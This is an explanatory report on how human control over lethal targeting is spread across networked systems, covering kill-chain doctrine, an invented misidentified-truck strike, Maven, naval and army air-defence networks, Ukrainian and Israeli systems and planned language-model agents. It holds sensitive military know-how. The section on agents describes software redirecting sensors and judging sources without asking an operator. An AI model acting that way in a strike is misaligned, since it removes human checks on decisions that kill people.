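# Human Control When Targeting Decisions Are Spread Across Networked Machine Systems

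## What is a sensor-to-shooter network?

A sensor-to-shooter network links sensors, databases, software, people and weapons so that military forces can strike the targets they detect. The sensors can be radars, satellites, drone cameras or receivers that intercept radio signals, and the weapons can be aircraft, artillery, missiles or small explosive drones. Computers combine and sort the incoming reports, and staff read and confirm them and approve attacks. The operator who first notices a target may never learn which weapon hit it, and the soldier who fires may never see it.

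Armed forces call the steps of such a strike the kill chain. American doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual that the US services share, sets out the inputs and intended outputs of each step. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds detail on who does the work. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows more use of artificial intelligence in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relays internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The Air Force released its new edition on 1 May, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

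The six steps matter most for targets that nobody planned for. Staff can prepare an attack on a fixed site three or four days ahead. But they may have only minutes to attack a vehicle that appears on a road during the day's operations, so they run the steps quickly and partly at the same time.

### One strike, from detection to damage report

The strike described below is fictional, but its steps come from the American manuals. An army is fighting along a river. Enemy rockets have been hitting its only bridge, and its commander has told the staff to look for mobile launchers.

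**Find.** Before dawn, an aircraft scans the far bank with radar and picks up dozens of moving objects. Software filters out those that are too small or too slow and marks one that remains, a large vehicle leaving a wood. An operator looks at the mark and nominates the object for a closer look. The operator could also have discarded it, kept watching it or passed it to the slower planning process. Staff at the operations centre had written the criteria for a detection beforehand, under the commander's guidance. The object is now a potential target with a known place and time, but it has not yet been identified.

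**Fix.** An officer diverts a drone to identify the vehicle and find its exact location. The network must then perform data fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture, and this takes judgement. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes a radar that shows 45 miles per hour and a camera tracker that shows 38. The readings could come from two vehicles, or from one seen at different angles and with different delays. In the invented strike, the software treats them as one vehicle. Image-recognition software then labels it a probable rocket launcher. An analyst sees a truck with a long covered load and agrees with the label.

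The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification. The first is whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, the second is what type of platform it is, and the third, where possible, is what its operators intend to do. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps at the first level for aircraft, which show that they are friendly by sending a coded reply to a radio query. A missing reply is not enough to identify an aircraft as hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment can fail. The truck has no IFF equipment, so the analyst relies on its shape, location and behaviour. The fix step provides the next step with a positive identification, an accurate location and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed.

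**Track.** The network now holds a track, its running record of one detected object's position, movement and assigned identity. Software updates the record with each new report while an operator watches. The truck drives into a village, and the drone loses it behind buildings for four minutes. When a truck comes out on the other side, the software attaches the new detection to the old track and keeps the label "launcher". Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, staff who lose a track will probably have to repeat the fix, and perhaps the find as well, but someone first has to notice the loss. The operator sees an unbroken line on the map and passes on an identity that no one has checked since the drone lost the first truck.

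**Target.** This can be the longest step. Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the forces' own orders on when they may use force) and the list of places they must not strike. They also estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons but does not fire. Here it ranks the truck above two other targets and displays three ways to hit it: a rocket battery that is ready now, a jet nine minutes away and a drone with a small warhead. The commander picks the battery and approves the strike. The battery then receives the approved target, with coordinates in a format its equipment can use.

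**Engage.** The order travels over a data link to the crew, who must receive and understand it. Under the manual, identification continues throughout the engagement in case something changes, but the crew has only coordinates and the word "launcher". A computer calculates the trajectory and a soldier fires.

**Assess.** The drone films a burning truck, software compares the pictures from before and after the strike, and an analyst reports a hit. This first assessment covers whether the weapon struck and how much damage it did. The truck was carrying irrigation pipe and the launcher is still in a barn in the village, but the network's records show the launcher as destroyed.

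In some strikes, the people involved are much closer together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out all six steps. Its crew would have watched the village with their own camera and known about the four minutes.

### Who chose the truck?

The commander approved the strike, but other people and programs had already shaped the decision by filling the screen the commander chose from. Whoever wrote the radar criteria decided what counted as a detection. The fusion software and the analyst classified the track, a ranking formula put it first, and a matching program cut the available weapons to three. The commander could refuse all three, but nothing on the screen indicated that this might be a different truck.

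A cut-off score chosen long before a strike can determine whom targeting software classes as an enemy. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack built from technologies that the group says advanced militaries already use. In it, software rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and classifies anyone who scores seven or above as a member. A man called Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The analyst had no part in setting the cut-off, and if it had been eight, the software would not have classed Christo as an enemy.

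So officers' assurances about final decisions can be true without resolving the difficulty. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula instead distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The invented strike met both standards, since a human made the final decision and the software only supported it. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) asks whether analysts are merely approving what the system recommends, and whether they understand why it recommends it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) raises a related worry about suppliers, that a human can be nominally in charge of a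 decision while an outside company effectively determines the options or the model's behaviour.

Commanders have always worked from other people's summaries, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Filtering information for commanders is therefore not new, but Davidovic argues that having software interpret it is. Older fusion software needed people to set its goals and data formats in advance. An agent built on a large language model could take an instruction in plain words, direct sensors to collect more data, weigh a drone image against a patrol report that contradicts it, and give the commander a finished account. Davidovic concludes that human judgement in that part of the chain becomes ineffectual, and that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents for fusion in lethal operations under present or foreseeable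 conditions. That is a strong conclusion about systems whose actual use is, by Davidovic's own account, unclear. But fusion can limit human judgement even without a language model. In the truck example, once fusion has merged two vehicles into one track, the person giving approval sees only one track.

### From chain to web

The oldest arrangement ties a particular sensor to a particular weapon, as when an artillery unit's radar locates enemy guns for that unit's own batteries. A kill web is a kill chain in which any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a shift from a point-to-point chain to a web of nodes that share data and fuse it into a common, continuously updated picture.

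Eshel's *Sensor to Shooter Chains Turn into Kill Webs* reports that software in a 2021 US Army exercise connected 15 sensors and 19 weapon systems. If every sensor could serve every weapon, there would be 285 possible pairs (15 × 19), compared with about 15 if the links were fixed. No one can weigh 285 pairs in the time available. One program searched the sensor feeds for targets, another matched weapons to them, and the commander saw dozens of sensor and weapon combinations for each target. After the commander chose one, a third program sent the order and the network released the other weapons for new tasks. The whole sequence took a few seconds.

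Armed forces want webs because they offer more paths to a completed strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Critical Attributes that Create a Kill Chain Advantage* (2023) explains that having more paths lets a force go on fighting after it loses some of its nodes and makes it harder for the enemy to predict where an attack will come from. The same flexibility makes human control harder. A crew in a fixed chain can learn how its sensor behaves and where it is weak, but a crew in a web may be firing on data from a sensor it has never worked with. A wrong identification can also reach every weapon that shares the picture.

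The first sensor-to-shooter networks were built for air defence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began to operate SAGE, in which computers combined reports from many radars and helped controllers steer fighters towards approaching bombers. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularised the term "network-centric warfare" for the idea that linked forces would outfight stronger ones that lacked the links. Putting the idea into practice took longer, because each US service had built tactical networks that could not exchange data with the others'. Joint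 all-domain command and control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect all the services' sensors in one network and, according to USNI News' *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)*, to cut the time for decisions from days to hours, minutes or possibly seconds. The Pentagon compares it to Uber, whose software matches a rider with a driver, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). In September 2021 the US Air Force used AI for the first time to help identify targets in a live kill chain, The Ploughshares Monitor reports. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to put one AI-enabled system, Palantir's Maven, at the centre of its effort to link sensors and shooters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In that year's campaign against Iran, US forces used AI in striking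 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn account by a Pentagon official that Task & Purpose confirmed.

### Why "human in the loop" fits a weapon better than a network

Much of the public argument about machines and killing concerns autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted on its release, defines these as weapons that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention" by a person. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition, but the American one captures the usual idea. The invented strike involved no autonomous weapons, since the rocket that hit the truck flew to coordinates that a commander had approved.

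*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that directs weapons, because the choice of target increasingly happens there. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse, over replacing them. CSIS has a point about software that could run a strike from start to finish. Its proposed wording, however, keeps the test of "without further intervention", which would exclude the invented strike because a commander did intervene. CSIS also wants the directive to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would be much broader and would probably include the program that merged the two trucks.

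The vocabulary of the "loop" has the same problem. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the standard definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it can attack by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

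Even for one weapon, whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, a guided missile that fighters fire at other aircraft. A human is in the loop when the pilot decides to launch, but out of it when the missile guides itself to the target. With a missile, one can at least specify which of the two decisions one means. In the invented strike, all three labels apply at once. The commander was in the loop, the operator watching the track was on it, and nobody was looking when the radar software discarded the smaller returns.

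DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the labels altogether, partly because they set no standard for what the human contributes. An officer who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as much as one who understands the attack. The labels also draw attention away from the people who designed and tested the system. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, while the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli would instead look at the whole system of people and machines and ask how far humans retain control over it.

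For the burnt truck, that means asking who had control: the commander who approved the strike, the operator who could have asked for a second look, or the staff and engineers whose settings determined what both of them saw. It also means asking who should answer to the driver's family, when each person in the chain did part of the job and none of them meant to hit a truck full of pipe. The identity on the track was open to doubt for four minutes and wrong after that. The last, more practical question is who was in a position to see this, and whether that person could have stopped the rocket.

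## How do today's networks turn sensor data into a strike?

In 2026 American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose ground targets in Iran. The platform does most of what the software did in the invented strike, and people move each target through it step by step on a screen. Air-defence crews have much less time. Their networks merge radar data from several ships or batteries into one picture almost at once, which lets a crew fire at an aircraft that its own radar never detected. In both kinds of network, engineers and staff officers make many of the decisions before any target appears, by writing categories, rankings and rules into the software.

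### Maven: from a yellow box to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, at first to sort drone footage. Google worked on it but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main partner and built the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the military wanted the system because cameras were collecting far more than analysts could watch. The technology chief of one satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that before such software his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

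Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version in 2024. Users see the result as a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war". She said white dots on the map show an object's coordinates, its elevation and whether it is friend or foe.

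**Detection.** Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, scan the pictures and draw a yellow box around each potential target. An analyst confirms or rejects each label, but can confirm only the categories that developers have chosen. Manson recounts that in one early case Microsoft found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. The label "person" did not distinguish a fighter from a child. The models have since improved, Manson adds, but someone still chooses the categories. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

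**Nomination.** Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed an audience how a detection enters the targeting process. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes his description of the step: "left click, right click, left click". What happens next depends on how the staff have set up the program. A brochure for a related product, Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), gives an idea of the options, though it does not mention Maven. Each target sits on a board with a column for each stage, such as "In Investigation" or "Sent for Approval". Authorised users define the stages and set the approvals that sensitive targets need. They can connect the board to a no-strike list and have it warn them when the intelligence on a target is getting old. The software logs every change.

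A board like this can make a check compulsory, which is hard to do in a busy operations room that relies on telephones and paper. It can also omit a check, and then nobody later in the process will notice that it is missing. According to the brochure, an imagery analyst would see only the columns relevant to that job. This protects secrets, but an analyst who doubted a picture might never learn that the target had gone forward for a strike.

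**Weapon pairing.** An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for the target and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Sorting by these factors favours weapons that are close and can strike quickly. Expected harm to civilians affects the choice only if someone builds it into the ranking or the commander weighs it separately.

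The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result through the sensors. Stanley said the work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow and tedious, but some of them also meant that another person looked at the target. A single program removes that second look unless its designers build one in.

The last link to the weapon can be automatic too. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that once a person approves a target, the software can connect sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In their example, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads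 Palantir's UK defence work, said the military customer decides how far to automate, within legal bounds. This is a supplier's account of what its product can do. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, reports a more modest example, an exercise in which a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while loading and deploying a launcher by transport plane.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified networks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can now ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Because these reports feed into the next list, a mistaken one, like the report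 that recorded the truck as a destroyed launcher, could affect which targets are listed before anyone corrects it.

Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, which is much harder to check than a count of vehicles. Palantir's documents list further tools, including assistants that users can equip with their own organisation's data. CSIS relied for much of this on company documents and demonstrations, and a 2023 demonstration in which an assistant proposed courses of action showed a planned capability. Exactly which of these functions staff used in Iran is not public. The model's supplier may also change, and a different model may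 well rank the same targets differently. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and other companies have since agreed to put their models on classified networks.

### How fast, and with how many people?

Maven spread quickly once the war began. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Earlier estimates do not fit these figures well. Manson reported more than 25,000 accounts in March, while CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by assuming that Palantir's claimed growth rate had continued. NATO has its own version, and *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre,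 2025) describes staff training on it.

Officials and the supplier provided most of the public figures on speed. In August 2024, a general of the 18th Airborne Corps gave one of the earlier figures, saying that staff could pass a target digitally in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

| Claim | Period | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Exercises, 2023–24 | Probasco, who interviewed users and developers |
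| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | Published 2026 | An unnamed NGA official, in Manson's book, as CSIS relates |
| 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours in Iran | From 28 February 2026 | The US government, according to Manson on Democracy Now! |
| One person did in two weeks the planning for twice as many targets as 50 to 100 people had done in six months for the 2003 war | March 2026 | Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also on Democracy Now! |
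| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | To early April 2026 | The White House, as Klare reports |

The first-day figure is the best known, and CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson points out that AI was not solely responsible. The figure is also a poor guide to how fast the network can find and hit a new target, because staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war starts, and Sankar's own example concerns two weeks of planning. That day's strikes included one on a girls' school in Minab. The average over the whole 38 days was about 340 targets a day.

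Sankar's figures are inconsistent. Fifty people working for six months do about 1,300 weeks of work on roughly 1,000 targets. One person working for two weeks on 2,000 targets would be more than a thousand times as productive, but Sankar then said the software makes American service members 50 times more productive than the enemy. The exercise figure from the 18th Airborne Corps is better supported, but it compares soldiers on a range with a cell fighting a war.

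Army leaders wanted more than this. Probasco reports that their goal was for firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

None of these figures includes a count of mistakes. The number of targets struck cannot show whether Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, as CSIS maintains. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), one of the few outside attempts to look at results, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

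### Firing on another unit's radar

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) came long before Maven. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s and first tested a prototype at sea in 1990. Their paper *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) explains that each ship in a group sees a slightly different part of the sky, because mountains block one radar and bad conditions limit what another can detect. This makes it hard to tell which of the ships' tracks are the same aircraft.

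Older data links let ships exchange finished tracks. In CEC, each ship or aircraft sends out its radar measurements before anyone has filtered them. A processor on every unit lines up the incoming data with its own, gives more weight to the more accurate radars, and combines everything into a composite track. Since all the processors do the same calculation on the same data, all the crews get the same picture. When one radar loses an aircraft behind a hill, the track carries on with data from the others. (The drone that lost the truck in the village had no such help.)

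IFF replies go into the composite track as another kind of measurement. Software then uses a set of rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, to decide what the object is. The rules can use the object's speed, its position relative to borders and air routes, and its IFF codes. An operator at one designated control unit can enter the rules, and every unit in the network applies them.

If a ship has not detected a target that the others are tracking, its combat system can automatically point its radar at the target's position. The radar can accept a weaker signal than usual because that position is already known. A ship can even fire a missile and guide it towards the target with another unit's radar data, without detecting the target itself. The designers wrote that this is "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning it looks much like any other engagement. The control unit can also switch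 on automated engagement recommendations for the whole force.

So the important choices are the weights given to each radar, the rules for identity and the criteria for a threat. The Navy gains a great deal from having every ship share them. But a second ship that applies the same rules to the same data will reach the same answer, right or wrong, so its agreement doesn't independently confirm the first ship's result. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards because they all depend on the same thing. The designers had met a version of this problem in false tracks, which radars produce from clutter such as waves and terrain. A rate of false tracks that was acceptable on one ship was often too high once a whole network shared the results, so the designers added further processing. They also reported that CEC needed no new operators and reduced the workload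 of the existing ones. That helps in a crowded control room, but it means CEC adds no one whose job is to question the composite picture.

This network is widely used. A 2018 reprint of an article by Bath (2002) reports more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps ground units with CEC. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Kunstmann, 2025) lists current versions for cruisers, destroyers, carriers and radar aircraft.

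The US Army's equivalent is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). According to CSIS's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*, it lets a Patriot missile battery fire using another unit's radar data, so the battery can defend an area larger than its own radar covers. It also makes two batteries less likely to waste missiles on the same target. *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, describes one fire-control network linking operations centres, Patriot launchers and two types of radar. Soldiers in the operations centres monitor and direct both the sensors and the engagements. In a test described in Shephard Media's *IAMD Battle Command System in new test*, an interceptor used data from both radar types to destroy a low-flying drone standing in for a cruise missile.

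The Army sums up the idea as "any sensor, best weapon" in U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, and software helps determine which weapon is best. Software also affects what the network can detect. A representative of the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, told Naval Technology's sister publication in 2025 that a planning program recommends where to place equipment for the best coverage.

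Networks of this kind can increase as well as reduce the time people have to decide. Northrop Grumman promises soldiers "unprecedented time to make accurate decisions" in *NGCs IBCS Achieves Initial Operational Capability* (2023). This is a sales claim, but a plausible one, because a radar far in front of a battery can detect a missile earlier than the battery's own radar. Whether the crew uses the extra time to check the target's identity depends on training and orders. The Army declared IBCS ready for initial use in 2023, but its performance in testing is harder to judge because DOT&E put its evaluation in a classified report.

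### What Ukraine and Israel have confirmed

Ukraine's Delta began as a shared map that volunteers and the defence ministry developed so that drone crews, scouts and headquarters could see what the others had found. The government approved it for use across the armed forces in February 2023. In 2024 the ministry said that image-recognition software linked to Delta was finding up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry's figure counts detections and does not show how many were correct or led to a strike. Targets marked on Delta can reach the guns through different programs, and artillery units have used several, including Kropyva, which helps crews calculate their fire, and GIS Arta, which distributes targets among the available guns.

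American software has supported this effort from outside. Manson said on Democracy Now! that after the 2022 invasion the United States gave Ukraine what it called "points of interest" rather than targets, to avoid counting as a direct participant in the war. In one case it reported a suspected mobile missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. The wording left the legal decision to Ukraine, although most of the work of finding the launcher had already been done elsewhere.

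Israel's army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew). In November 2023, the army wrote on its website that the system quickly extracts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst, with the aim of fully matching the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting there in May 2021.

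In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. By their account, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at one stage, while the Gospel marked buildings. Officers said they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man, although a check had found the system wrong in about one case in ten. They also said that the number of people on the list depended on where the cut-off score was set.

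The army rejected this description. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the database exists, but they disagree about what it produced and how much checking followed. The public cannot settle this from the army's statements or anonymous testimony alone.

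### Agents that choose what to look at next

In all these networks, people or fixed rules mostly decide where the sensors point, but developers now want software to do more of this. Lattice, the arms company Anduril's battle-management platform, already combines data from sensors that use different formats and picks out what seems important. According to Davidovic's summary of the company's account, Lattice can recommend sending a drone for another look when data is poor, and can pass tasks to crewed or uncrewed equipment. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice runs on agents built around a language model.

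Such an agent works in a loop. The language model reads an instruction, plans some steps and calls a tool, such as a database or a drone camera. It then checks the result and tries something else if it has not reached its goal. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches the available feeds and finds that three cameras have caught a scrap of blue that fits the hostage's clothes, a clue nobody had programmed it to look for. It then returns a probable answer with its reasons.

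An agent can treat conflicting reports in a similar way. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request is for a different number of trucks. An older program might average the numbers or discard some. An agent could conclude that the mismatch matters, perhaps because some trucks are hidden, and send another sensor to look without asking an operator first.

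This could catch errors that fixed rules miss, and an agent might well have requested a second look at the truck coming out of the village. But it also leaves the agent to choose, during the operation, which source to rely on and when it has enough information. In CEC, by contrast, engineers can read and test the rule that classifies a track as hostile. Davidovic imagines one part of the agent writing a short description of the situation, such as "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area", for the other parts to work from. If that description is wrong, the other parts will all work from the same mistake.

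The Pentagon plans to use agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This "Agent Network" is one of seven leading projects in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The strategy called for a first demonstration with users within six months, and for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A 30-day limit leaves little time to find out how a new model handles conflicting sensor reports, and testers might have to begin again with the next release. Days after the strategy came out, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

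These documents show what the Pentagon intends and is paying for. The closest public example of such an agent at work is in a March 2026 Palantir blog post described by CSIS. In that example, detections from drone sensors went into Maven, and an agent suggested what to do next. No public account shows an agent directing sensors on its own in a strike that killed someone.

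## What do doctrine and international rules require of people?

Two sets of rules apply to a strike by a sensor-to-shooter network. Targeting doctrine sets out what people should check before an attack, and policies on autonomous weapons limit what a machine may do without a person. Neither fully covers decision-support software such as Maven, because targeting doctrine mainly regulates the people who use the software and most weapons policies apply only to systems that can attack.

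### The joint targeting cycle

American forces plan attacks through a six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle, which covers a whole campaign. It is easy to confuse with the kill chain, which also has six steps but runs inside the cycle's fifth phase when a target appears unexpectedly. The account below follows the 2018 edition of JP 3-60 because the revision the Pentagon approved in April 2026 is known mainly from internal documents. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the American strike on the school in Minab, lists the same six phases.

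Suppose the army on the river learns that the enemy reloads its rocket launchers at a depot upstream, and the army's staff have three days to plan an attack.

In phase one, the commander sets objectives and limits. The objective might be to keep the bridge open, and one limit might be to leave the power station alone. Target checks come later, and everyone who does one will measure the target against this guidance.

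Phase two is target development and prioritisation. Analysts build an electronic folder on the depot that records where it is, what it does for the enemy and what stands nearby. They have to confirm that it is a lawful military objective now, not just when it was first entered in a database. According to Just Security, doctrine requires officers to review intelligence from all available sources rather than simply accept the target's existing label.

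In phase three, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons could destroy the depot and what else each would damage. In phase four, the commander approves a list of targets, and the staff assign them to units. In phase five, those units plan and carry out the attack, and they should check that nothing important has changed since the commander approved the targets. In phase six, combat assessment, analysts judge what the attack achieved and whether to recommend another.

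A military lawyer takes part at each level of command but mostly works from the facts in the target folder. A Just Security analysis points out that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have exposed the error. It concludes that the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify, even when an intelligence agency supplied the classification. Sharing the duty gives several people a chance to catch a mistake, but it also lets each of them assume that someone else has checked.

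### Vetting is not validation

In phase two, target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Target validation, also in phase two, checks whether the target, as described in its folder, fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

If the enemy turned the depot into a clinic last year but the folder still describes a depot, the target can pass validation, because a fuel and ammunition depot is a lawful target and destroying it would help keep the bridge open. Vetting is meant to catch the change, but it can work only if the people doing it consult newer information than the record they are checking.

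A 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets standards for both checks. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the instruction's warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can in extreme cases do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. Before intelligence agencies help vet a target, its folder must include at least a basic entry on possible collateral damage and a statement of what intelligence the attack would gain or lose. (Destroying a radio mast, for instance, ends the chance to listen to its transmissions.) A folder without these counts as incomplete under the instruction.

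Accounts differ on whether staff must have a target vetted. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes vetting as required, but it is reportedly optional. If it is, staff can correctly validate a target and pass it to a commander even though no outside agency has examined the record they relied on.

### Estimating harm to civilians

Planners use collateral damage estimation to predict how an attack will affect civilians and civilian property. An older instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff combined this method with the rules on no-strike lists, which had been in a separate document. Planners first ask whether they have positively identified the target. They then look for civilian or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects. If there are any, they ask whether a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack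 would spare them. If some risk remains, they estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander decides whether to strike.

Every later answer depends on the first. If planners have mislabelled a clinic as a depot, they will look for civilians around the building but may count nobody inside it, so their estimate can be too low even when the arithmetic is correct. Software that speeds up the calculation does not correct the mislabelling.

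A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Staff keep it separate from the restricted target list, which holds lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night. The no-strike list covers only the places that someone has entered, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a building is a lawful target. But software that checks coordinates against the list will return the same "no match" for a barracks and for an unlisted school.

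Allies read these lists differently. Under *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, the North Atlantic Council designates the protected entities. Germany noted in a reservation that the council may list a place for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law. Italy stated in its own reservation that forces obtain positive identification in phase five only for targets that appear during operations. NATO also adds a step called "exploit" to its kill chain, between "engage" and "assess".

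In a reservation to the edition of NATO doctrine that the British government publishes, the United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. NATO defines a target as any area, structure, object or person against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create an effect. American doctrine limits targets to those that perform a function for the enemy. An American and a European officer on a shared network could therefore see the same symbol marked "target" and expect different checks to have been made.

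### Who may order the shot?

Engagement authority is the power to permit a unit to attack a particular target. A joint force commander holds this authority and can delegate it. A senior officer will often keep it for a planned attack near civilians. Air defence leaves less time, so commanders may delegate it to a regional centre or to the crew at the launcher. They can also delegate the authority to identify an aircraft separately from the authority to engage it. One officer then declares the aircraft hostile, and another, who may be looking at the same fused track, permits the shot.

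Commanders also control air-defence crews with a standing order called the weapons control status. Its three settings differ most in how crews must treat unidentified aircraft.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | An unidentified aircraft | A friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire | The crew may fire |
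| Weapons tight | Only aircraft positively identified as hostile | The crew must not fire | The crew may fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew must not fire, with the same exceptions | The crew must not fire, with the same exceptions |

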